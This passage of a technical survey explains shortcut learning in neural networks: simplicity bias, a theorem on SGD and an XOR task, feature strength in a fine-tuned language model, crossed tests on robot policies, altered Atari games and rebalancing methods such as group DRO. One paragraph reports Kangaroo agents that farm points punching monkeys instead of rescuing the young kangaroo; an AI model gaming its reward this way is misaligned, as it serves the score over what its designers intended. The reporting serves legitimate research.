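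Lim and colleagues argue that the preference for large margins is not the whole explanation, because in their analysis the shortcut can still dominate when training controls the margins. Puli and colleagues assume that the core feature takes exactly the same value in every example of a class, which makes equal margins possible, whereas Lim and colleagues assume that examples vary within each cluster, as real images do.

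### Simplicity bias

Gradient descent can also learn a shortcut first because it is simpler to compute. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary that best classifies the data using that feature. For example, a feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs only one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range, it needs four. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to rely on the simplest features.

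To measure how much the network relied on a feature, they shuffled its values among the test examples, which removed the feature's connection to the label. A drop in accuracy to 50% meant that the network depended on the feature, and no change meant that the network ignored it.

Researchers trained several kinds of network on data with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which was enough on its own to classify every example correctly. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature. Shuffling all the complex features at once made no difference, even in a test with 249 of them. The same kinds of network could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple one.

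In another experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on the four networks' output.

The bias can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature slightly unreliable, so that it predicted only 95% of labels correctly, while the complex features still predicted all of them. The networks used the simple feature alone and scored about 95%, even though the researchers had searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings to find the best result.

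They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, whose inputs were one simple feature, one feature with three bands and many noise features. After training, the weights on the simple feature were far larger than those on the banded one. This held even when the simple feature separated the classes by a much smaller distance, so the size of the separation alone does not explain the preference.

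Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a network can have a large margin in its hidden layers, where gradient descent operates, and a small one in the input. So the networks in these experiments learned boundaries very close to the data, but this need not contradict Puli and colleagues, who attribute shortcut learning to a preference for large margins.

These experiments all used classifiers. A cloned policy that chooses between a few actions can be trained with the same loss, so the same arithmetic applies while it learns from recordings. The experiments did not test what happens when a policy's actions change its later observations.

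### A proof for the whole course of training

Many of the proofs above treat the network as nearly linear or describe only the start of training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a nonlinear network through a full training run. Each example in the task is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number by itself gives any information about the answer, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a shortcut that equals the right answer except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are random.

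The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, sets the sum to zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by an output weight. Training uses the logistic loss and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases.

Phase Ia is very short. By its end, every neuron's weight on the shortcut has the same sign as its output weight, so each weight makes the other grow.

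In phase Ib, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR pattern can also grow exponentially, but they start with a much smaller push and hardly rise above their initial size in this short phase. By the end of the phase, the network's answer on a typical example is the value of the third number.

Phase II takes up most of training. The network is now confident on most examples, which fit the correlation, so these contribute little gradient and the shortcut weights grow more slowly. The same confidence suppresses the XOR weights exponentially, which is a form of gradient starvation in a network that can learn new features as it trains.

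The theorem states that, with high probability, accuracy after about log(d)/η steps is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the exceptions, where C is a large constant. As d grows, accuracy therefore approaches 1 on the majority and 0 on the exceptions. This happens even when there are enough training examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem assumes an extreme correlation. The fraction of exceptions must be much smaller than 1/log(d), where d is the number of inputs, so it shrinks to zero as d grows. Many practical cases differ, such as the brake light recording, where the fraction stays at 2%.

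LaBonte and Muthukumar need the assumption only in phase II, and they offer preliminary evidence about what happens without it. The shortcut weights grow at a rate proportional to 1 − λ minus the network's typical confidence on the majority, where λ is the fraction of examples that are exceptions. If λ is 10%, the weights start to shrink once that confidence passes 90%, because the confident errors on the exceptions then push the weights down more than the majority examples push them up. As the weights shrink, the suppression weakens and the network has a chance to learn XOR.

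In simulations with 100 inputs and 10 neurons, several neurons began to learn XOR at around step 500 if exceptions were common enough. Others kept computing the shortcut, so the network retained it. In similar simulations with 50 neurons, the network eventually classified both the majority and the exceptions correctly.

They also show that, in a simplified model of one neuron, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. Reducing exceptions from 10% to 1% would therefore slow the learning of the core feature by a factor of about four, but not prevent it. This has not yet been proved for the full network.

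Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also found that a shortcut's lead can be temporary. On Colored MNIST, their network learned the digits' colour first, but shape later became dominant. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. Their theory predicts that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut and that SGD with small batches favours the core feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. Its prediction does not contradict the XOR theorem, which requires large batches, where the gradient has little randomness.

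### Feature strength in a language model

A 2026 experiment tested whether one can predict which of two features a language model will follow. The researchers defined 37 features of a text, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and lying or accurate. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two categories that differed in two features at once. In one such contest between features, the first category was Spanish code and the second was English prose. When the model was then tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. The researchers could use 663 of the possible feature pairs, and they trained on each pair twice, once with the correlation in each direction, for a total of 1,326 contests.

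A single score for each feature, called its strength, predicted most of the results. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts how decisively the model will follow one feature over the other. When the researchers left a pair of features out of the score calculation, the scores still correctly predicted which one the model would follow 92.4% of the time. For probes, small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations, the figure was 96.5%. Brown and Young found a similar pattern in their maze agents.

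For probes, a feature's strength depends mainly on how much it changes the model's average activations. The researchers derive a probe's preference between two features as the difference between the squared sizes of the changes they cause. The two-feature model follows the same rule, since reversing the shortcut there leaves a difference of 9a − a. Activations predicted strength less well in fine-tuning, where a single planted word or symbol could be much stronger than its effect on the average activations suggested.

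The strongest features included the language of a passage and leetspeak, spelling that replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest, which matters for anyone training a classifier to detect them. In one contest, the emotional passages in training were also the false ones. Given an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, the model then put it in the unemotional, truthful category with odds of about 270 to 1. When the fine-tuning was repeated on a model with 27 billion parameters, all the safety-related features were stronger, but only harmful advice was much stronger.

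The researchers also trained the model to behave differently in the two categories, for example by writing cheerfully in one and gloomily in the other. This is closer to training a policy, because the model chose what to write. Where one feature was clearly stronger, the trained behaviour always depended on the same feature as the classifier. These checks used an earlier set of 21 features.

Models usually relied more on the intended feature when the fine-tuning prompt named it. The neutral prompt asked only for category X or Y, while the new prompt also described the feature that separated them and asked the model to ignore everything else. In the larger model, this worked even for lying. It had little effect on probes, and naming a feature that was already very strong sometimes weakened it.

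The scores do not always predict which feature a model will follow. For some pairs of features, reversing the direction of the correlation changed which one the model followed, and the researchers could not explain why. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same answer.

AI tools carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. Language models also wrote and labelled the passages. The researchers only spot-checked these passages and considered them the greatest risk. They thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account around an 80% chance of being correct.

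## How can one tell that a policy relies on a shortcut?

The most direct test is to change the cue while keeping the right action the same, and see whether the policy's behaviour changes. This requires no access to the policy's internals, but the tester has to know which cue to change. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search for unknown cues, and others that measure how much a cue controls the computation inside a network.

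### Building a crossed test

A crossed test needs at least two tasks and two values of the cue. Gerigk and colleagues adopted the design of Xing and colleagues, training a policy on two simulated tasks, each with its own camera viewpoint. They first tested each task from its training viewpoint, which shows whether the policy can do the tasks at all, and then tested each task from the other's viewpoint.

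The tester also needs a rule for deciding which task the policy attempted, since a robot can reach for the wrong object and then drop it. In these tasks the robot had to pick up a bowl whose location depended on the task. An episode counted as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong location when it first closed. The shortcut rate is a fraction of all crossed episodes, including those in which the robot did nothing useful. No episode can be both a success and a shortcut, so subtracting both rates from 100% gives the share of episodes that were neither.

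The table gives results for three policies at the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs with 80 crossed episodes each. SmolVLA is a small vision-language-action model, and SmolVLA-V1 is the same design built on an older vision-language model.

| Policy | Success, usual viewpoints | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
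| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |

SmolVLA and π0 both failed the crossed test when judged by success alone, but only π0 went to the wrong location, which it did in about 79 of every 80 episodes. SmolVLA's failures must have had another cause. Perhaps the unfamiliar combination of view and task made its movements inaccurate. On a real robot, with cup colour as the cue, SmolVLA's success rate also fell in the crossed test, from 95% to 77.5%, again with no shortcut episodes.

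Testers should also compare the shortcut rate with the rate expected by chance. A policy that ignored both the instruction and the cue, and reached for one of two locations at random, would have a shortcut rate of about 50%. It would also reach for the right location about half the time, so testers should count attempts at the instructed task as well as completed ones.

Some cues prompt an extra action and do not point to a rival task. The tester can then present the same input with and without the cue and subtract one rate from the other:

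Δ = P(action | input with cue) − P(action | input without cue)

On a clear road, the light-only rule brakes 100% of the time with the brake light on and never with it off, a difference of 100 percentage points, while the intended policy has a difference of zero. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for a language model that called a search tool on 23.4% of maths problems with a cue and 1.7% without it, a difference of 21.7 points. The same cue made a difference of only 1.5 points in a model trained without the correlation, so most of the effect came from the training data. A model can run a useless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem, so the tester has to count the searches and not just check the answers.

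### Altered Atari games

Researchers discovered a shortcut in the game Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, by training a policy that people could read. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the positions of objects and the distances between them. The Pong agent's tree relied on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996.

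The researchers then tested ordinary neural network agents, trained on normal Pong, in a version where the opponent was invisible but still played. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. A decision-tree agent trained without any information about the opponent did well in both versions, so the altered game was still playable.

Later work looked for similar failures in many games. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced software that alters a game by overwriting its memory as it runs, with 50 variations of 16 games. The collection had grown to more than 224 variations by the time Blüml, Tatai and colleagues published a larger study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They took agents trained on the original versions of 17 games and tested them on altered versions without further training. One variation of Pong freezes the opponent while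 the ball is moving towards the agent. In this variation, the scores of agents trained with PPO and DQN, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, fell from 18 and 19 to −15. The score of an agent trained with a third algorithm, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6.

Most of the variations make the game easier, so greater difficulty cannot explain a lower score. To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA's performance, measured relative to random play, fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard algorithms did worse. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, stopping all the cars cut the PPO agent's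 score from 31 to about 8 and the DQN agent's from 27 to 0. IMPALA's score rose from 33 to 35.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores do not establish this for every game, because a drop in score does not identify the cue an agent used. In Boxing, the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1 when its character turned red, but the agent may have failed to recognise the red character without having relied on a shortcut. In Kangaroo, removing the enemies cut the PPO agent's score from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues had already found that agents in Kangaroo learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, because that earns more points than climbing up to rescue the young kangaroo. Such an agent loses its source of points when the monkeys are removed. It had learned what the reward encouraged, which is a different fault from relying on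 a spurious correlation. The evidence from Pong is stronger because the researchers had identified the cue before they removed it.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a newer test bed, should make such targeted tests easier. It rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. For example, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo or turn a bonus into a penalty, which they could not do by overwriting the original game's memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again tended to score lower on modified versions. Training an agent for 100 million steps takes under an hour on one graphics processor, so a researcher who suspects that an agent relies on a cue can test for it, change the training and test again on the same day.

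### Searching for unknown cues in text

A text dataset contains far too many possible cues to test by hand. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for text classifiers. In their main example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The search has five steps:

1. **Propose patterns.** A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, such as a negative word in the second sentence. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. This step produced 625 candidates.
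2. **Clean them up.** Language models check and repair the code, and software merges patterns that are nearly the same. This left 172.
3. **Test the correlation.** Statistical tests on one part of the data pick out patterns that accompany a particular label unusually often, and a separate part of the data has to confirm each result. The ten highest-scoring patterns went forward.
4. **Look at the exceptions.** The software collects examples in which the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. It then checks whether the trained classifier still chooses that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent. All ten patterns passed.
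5. **Edit the pattern out.** A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The code from the first step confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.

The last step measures Δp, the change in the classifier's probability for the pattern's usual label after the edit. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the average Δp is below −0.03 and statistically significant.

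By this standard, BERT, an older language model, used nine of the ten patterns, and a related model, RoBERTa, used six. Shared words had the largest effect. When the two sentences had more than two words in common, BERT tended to answer that the first implied the second, and removing the overlap lowered the probability of that answer by 15 percentage points on average. Both models were trained on the same data, but three patterns that BERT used had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, a difference that a list of correlations in the dataset could not have revealed.

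The pattern with the strongest correlation, a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second, failed the last step on both models. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present. Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But removing the pattern lowered the probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than for two patterns that passed on BERT, so it must have failed the significance requirement. It appears in only 1% of contradictions, and there may have been too few examples to tell whether the models use it.

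Their results on film reviews are better evidence for the same conclusion. The search found words such as "superb" and "stupid", which correlate strongly with the reviewer's opinion. When the editing step replaced these words without changing the opinion, BERT's predictions moved by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as one that BERT used.

The method can show that a model relies on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious. In a dataset of online comments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's estimated probability that a comment was toxic by 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava list insults among the spurious features, but an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic.

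The edits can also change the right label, though 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved it in a check. One edit often removes several patterns, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes. The search also misses any cue that a short piece of code cannot express, such as a writer's style. It found cues such as length and formatting in data about which chatbot responses people prefer, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any model used those cues.

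### Ranking images by their cues

A neuron in a trained network can detect features that are hard to detect with hand-written code, such as rippling water in a photograph. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) used such neurons to find spurious cues in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started with a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the neurons of such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. For each class, they selected the five neurons that contributed most to the network's decision. People then looked at the images that activated each neuron most and judged whether the neuron responded to the object or to something that merely appeared with it.

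Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. They then scored every image in those classes by how strongly it contained the spurious cues. For an image x of class c, the score is

spuriosity = (1/|S|) Σ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ

where S is the set of spurious neurons for the class, rᵢ(x) is the response of neuron i to the image, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its response across the class. If a class has two spurious neurons, and an image activates one of them two standard deviations more than average and the other one standard deviation more, the image scores 1.5. For otters, the images with the highest scores show otters in water, and those with the lowest show otters on land.

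With the ranking, one can test for a shortcut without collecting new images. Moayeri and colleagues define the spurious gap as a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked images of a class minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. All 89 models they tested were less accurate on the images without the cues, by 10% to 30%.

A model can rely on the cue even when the gap is small. In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the cue was present. For car wheels, accuracy was 54.2% lower on the images with the strongest cue, the body of a car. A car body also indicates the classes for whole cars, so models that relied on it gave one of those labels instead.

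A large gap is not proof either, since an otter on land may be harder to recognise for other reasons. Singla and Feizi had checked more directly by adding noise to the part of the image that contained the cue. For photographs of plasters (the class "band aid"), adding noise to the fingers reduced a standard network's accuracy by 41.54%. For drakes, noise on any of the spurious features reduced accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the core features reduced it by less than 5%.

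Moayeri and colleagues found that the gaps varied much more between classes than between models, and that models tended to have large gaps in the same classes. They conclude that a model's training data affects its reliance on spurious cues far more than its training method does. In contrast, the robot policies had shortcut rates from 0% to 100% even when they were trained on the same recordings. One possible reason is that the viewpoint and the instruction always agreed in those recordings, so the data did not favor either one, and the model's design and earlier training could have more influence. Moayeri and colleagues applied their rankings only to image classifiers, but the same scoring could in principle sort the frames of a driving recording.

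### Measuring a cue's influence inside a robot policy

Crossed tests on robots are slow, because each episode has to run to the point where the robot commits itself. Gerigk and colleagues developed a measure called the action margin that needs no episodes at all. A vision-language-action model turns the image and the instruction into tokens, which are lists of numbers that it updates layer by layer. It computes the movement from a group of action tokens. The action margin shows whether these tokens resemble those for the instructed task or those for the task that the cue suggests. The calculation has three steps:

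1. Run the model on the first image of every training recording with the recording's own instruction. Average the action tokens in the final layer to get one reference point for each task.
2. Run the first images of one task with the other task's instruction, which creates a crossed input x, and average its action tokens to get h(x).
3. Compare the distance from h(x) to c_task, the reference point for the instructed task, with its distance to c_cue, the reference point for the task that the cue accompanied:

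m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

The margin lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means the tokens are closer to the task the cue suggests. If the reference points are 10 units apart and h(x) is 8 units from the instructed task's point and 4 from the cue's, the margin is (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4. The method uses only first images because later ones depend on what the robot has already done.

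Gerigk and colleagues compared the margin with the shortcut rate across 21 combinations of seven models and three sizes of viewpoint difference. Kendall's correlation, which measures how similarly two quantities rank the same items, was 0.83. If there were no ties, the two measures ranked about 92% of all pairs in the same order. A developer could therefore use the margin to choose between models before running any robot, although this evidence comes from a single pair of simulated tasks.

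The margin can also help locate the shortcut within the network. In each layer, the action tokens use attention to draw information from the image, the instruction, the robot's state and one another. Attention knockout blocks one of these sources in one layer. Its effect is the margin of the intact model minus the margin with the source blocked, so a positive value means the source was shifting the action towards the cue.

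In the three models tested this way, information from the image pushed the action tokens towards the cue in the early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers then used the instruction to move the tokens back towards the right task, but in models that tended to follow the cue, this correction was weak or went the wrong way. SmolVLA had no shortcut episodes even though the cue affected its early layers, so the cue's influence at one point in a network does not show that the cue determines the action.

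A third measure, language share, compares the influence of the instruction with that of the cue. Take the line that joins the two tasks' reference points. Let S_L be how far the action tokens move along this line when the instruction changes and the image stays the same, and S_V how far they move when the visual cue changes and the instruction stays the same. Then

language share = |S_L| / (|S_L| + |S_V|)

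If changing the instruction moves the tokens 6 units and changing the cue moves them 2, the language share is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. A policy that depends entirely on the cue has a share near 0. Gerigk and colleagues tracked the share during training and found that without a countermeasure it rose too little or fell.

Language share is less reliable when training pushes it up directly. In one experiment, penalising attention from the action tokens to the image raised the share above 90% in every model evaluated. π0 still followed the cue in 68% of crossed episodes, and its successor π0.5 in 79%.

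### Why saliency maps and probes can mislead

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but it does not show how the network uses them. For the Pong agents, such maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are the objects a good player would watch. A good player might watch the opponent's paddle in order to aim past it, but these agents used it to work out where the ball was, and they could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible.

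Maps can also be too coarse to separate a core feature from a spurious one. Singla and Feizi show a photograph of a cougar behind wires in which the area highlighted for a neuron covers both. To find out which one the neuron detected, they altered the image to increase the neuron's response. This made the wires more prominent, but not the cougar.

A probe can show that a network's activations contain information about a cue, but the later layers may not use it. Gerigk and colleagues found that after task scrubbing, an adversarial method meant to stop policies from following visual cues, probes could still consistently identify the task from the image tokens, even in policies that had stopped following the cue.

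A failed probe is not conclusive either. A probe trained alongside the policies did no better than chance, because the way the network encoded the cue kept changing during training. New probes trained on the finished policies recovered the information.

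## What does rebalancing the training data achieve?

Rebalancing increases the influence of exceptions, which are examples where the shortcut indicates the wrong action. During training, exceptions push the shortcut's weight down, while all other examples push it up. Adding exceptions to the two-feature model of gradient descent lets us calculate the weight at which these effects balance.

### Where the shortcut settles

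Suppose the shortcut disagrees with the right action in a share r of the examples, while the core feature is always right. Let c be the amount the core feature adds to the margin, and s the amount the shortcut adds when it agrees. The margin is then c + s in ordinary examples and c − s in exceptions, and the average logistic loss is

L = (1 − r) log(1 + e^(−(c + s))) + r log(1 + e^(−(c − s)))

The shortcut's contribution settles where a small change in s no longer changes the loss:

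1. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives (1 − r)/(1 + e^(c + s)) = r/(1 + e^(c − s)). The left side is the upward push from ordinary examples, and the right side is the downward push from exceptions.
2. If the core contribution is large, both exponentials are much larger than 1, so the equation is nearly (1 − r)e^(−c − s) = re^(−c + s).
3. The factor e^(−c) cancels, which leaves e^(2s) = (1 − r)/r.
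4. Therefore s = ½ ln((1 − r)/r).

If a fraction r of the training examples are exceptions, s is ½ ln((1 − r)/r). This is about 1.47 when r is 5%, 1.95 at the brake light's 2%, and zero at 50%. If every exception counts k times, the ratio becomes (1 − r)/(kr). When r is 5%, a weight of 19 therefore makes s zero and removes the shortcut's contribution.

A shortcut contribution s of 1.47 doesn't necessarily cause errors. The policy gets an exception right whenever the core feature's contribution c is larger than s, and c keeps growing because the core feature is always right. But early in training, c is small and s is larger than the formula gives. With 5% exceptions and no contribution from the core feature, s would settle at ln 19, or 2.94. The policy starts getting the exceptions right only after c passes about 1.81.

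The derivation assumes that training lasts long enough for s to settle, that large weights are not penalised, and that the policy has no other way to fit the exceptions. The last assumption often fails for real networks. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) trained a similar model that also received 1,200 random numbers. Like the linear model of Puli and colleagues, it used the noise to memorise the exceptions. When Idrissi and colleagues discarded most of the ordinary examples, the model relied on the core feature. Giving the exceptions more weight also worked, but only if training stopped early.

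### Weighting and discarding examples

Inverse-frequency weighting requires a group label for every training example. The developer weights each example by one divided by the number of examples in its group, then trains as usual. Sampling every group equally often has the same effect on average. Waterbirds contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so a waterbird on land gets about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land.

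Subsampling needs the same labels. Before training, the developer randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which for Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Idrissi and colleagues found that subsampling still worked about as well as more complicated methods. It was also about seven times faster per pass than group distributionally robust optimisation, the method described next.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a partial explanation for max-margin classifiers. Their boundaries depend on the most extreme examples, and a large group tends to contain more of these. The paper proves that cutting the groups to equal size lowers the worst-group error when extreme values are fairly common.

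### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Fixed weights do not account for how hard each group is to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n_g is the number of examples in group g, and the sum covers only those examples. Training adjusts the group weights and the network together:

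1. Give each group a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw an example and calculate its loss ℓ.
3. Multiply its group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network by gradient descent, multiplying the step by the group's weight. Return to step 2.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 2 and 0. With η = 0.1, one update for each group changes the weights to about 0.55 and 0.45.

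Group DRO did better than fixed weights on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 64.8% for inverse-frequency weighting, which did slightly worse than ordinary training because it overemphasised the rarest group. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that if the loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, some set of fixed weights would give the same solution as group DRO. For neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex, such weights may not exist.

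Group DRO needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit its training data. Without it, every group's training loss approaches zero and there is no worst group left to improve. Because small groups are easier to overfit, Sagawa and colleagues also added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. Adding this term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

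### Working with fewer group labels

Labelling every training example can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of a first network to find examples that need more weight:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early, while it still makes mistakes.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on data in which each of these examples appears several times and every other example appears once.

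On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of its mistakes but only 1.2% of the training data. The network also misclassified many waterbirds on water, which fit the correlation but belong to the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set of mistakes lowered the final worst-group accuracy by 6 points. Replacing each mistake with a random image from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

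Just Train Twice still needs group labels on a validation set, which is held out for choosing the number of training steps and other settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. The validation set can be small, since 119 labelled images worked as well as the full set of about 1,200. But the developer has to know what the shortcut is to label them.

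Deep Feature Reweighting changes only the network's last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers have computed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe the procedure:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group, using a penalty that encourages it to ignore irrelevant features.
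4. Repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights.

This works only if the earlier layers have learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for an ordinary network, and from 38.4% to 94% for one trained without any exceptions. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

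Both had also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features. They also tested networks without pretraining, using images like those of Shah and colleagues, which pair a simple digit with a harder picture. Training a new last layer usually recovered the harder feature, even from networks that had always followed the digit. Recovery was poor when the digit predicted every training label and the harder picture showed a car or truck. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard important information before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by selecting features from all layers.

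### How the methods compare

The other standard image benchmark is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In the table, the "reported" figures come from Kirichenko and colleagues, except those for inverse-frequency weighting, which come from Sagawa and colleagues. The "retuned" figures come from Idrissi and colleagues, who ran the same wide search over training settings for every method and chose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

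| Method | Group labels it needs | Waterbirds, reported | Waterbirds, retuned | CelebA, reported | CelebA, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None; validation if retuned | 74.9% | 85.5% | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Training and validation | 88.0% | 87.6% | 83.3% | 84.3% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation | – | 89.1% | – | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
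| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 85.6% | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Validation, also used for retraining | 92.9% | – | 88.3% | – |

With well-chosen settings from the wide search, ordinary training came within 4 points of the best method on Waterbirds and about 7 on CelebA, so much of the special methods' apparent advantage disappeared. When models were chosen by average accuracy instead, every method scored 10 to 24 points lower, averaged over four datasets. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

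The best scores on Waterbirds have barely changed since 2022, but newer methods need less information. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA without any group labels, using generated images. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) pretrains image-text models to ignore backgrounds. Their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stays above 90% even when the later training data contain no exceptions, a case that neither weighting nor subsampling can handle.

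Results still depend heavily on the details of training. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) retrained only the last layer on fixed features from Waterbirds and CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with the ordinary objective, and averages for the robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. Some validation groups are also small, which adds to the uncertainty. The Waterbirds split in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) has 13 waterbirds on land for validation, so one image changes that group's accuracy by almost 8 points.

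Wrong labels also make rebalancing harder, because methods that give more weight to mistakes treat mislabelled examples as exceptions to the spurious correlation. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses wrong labels and spurious correlations together.

### Weighting the frames where the expert changes action

All of these benchmarks test classifiers. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* that shortcut learning has received much less attention in robotics than in computer vision. Policies do have an advantage when the shortcut is to repeat the previous action, because the exceptions are the frames in which the expert's action changes, and these can be identified from the recording itself.

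Wen and colleagues use this to weight driving data without any group labels:

1. Train a small network to predict the expert's next action from past actions alone, without any images.
2. Measure its squared error on every frame. The error is large where the expert responds to something new, such as a traffic light turning green.
3. Give frames with larger errors more weight, for example by multiplying the weight of those above a chosen percentile by a constant.
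4. Train the driving policy on the images with these weights.

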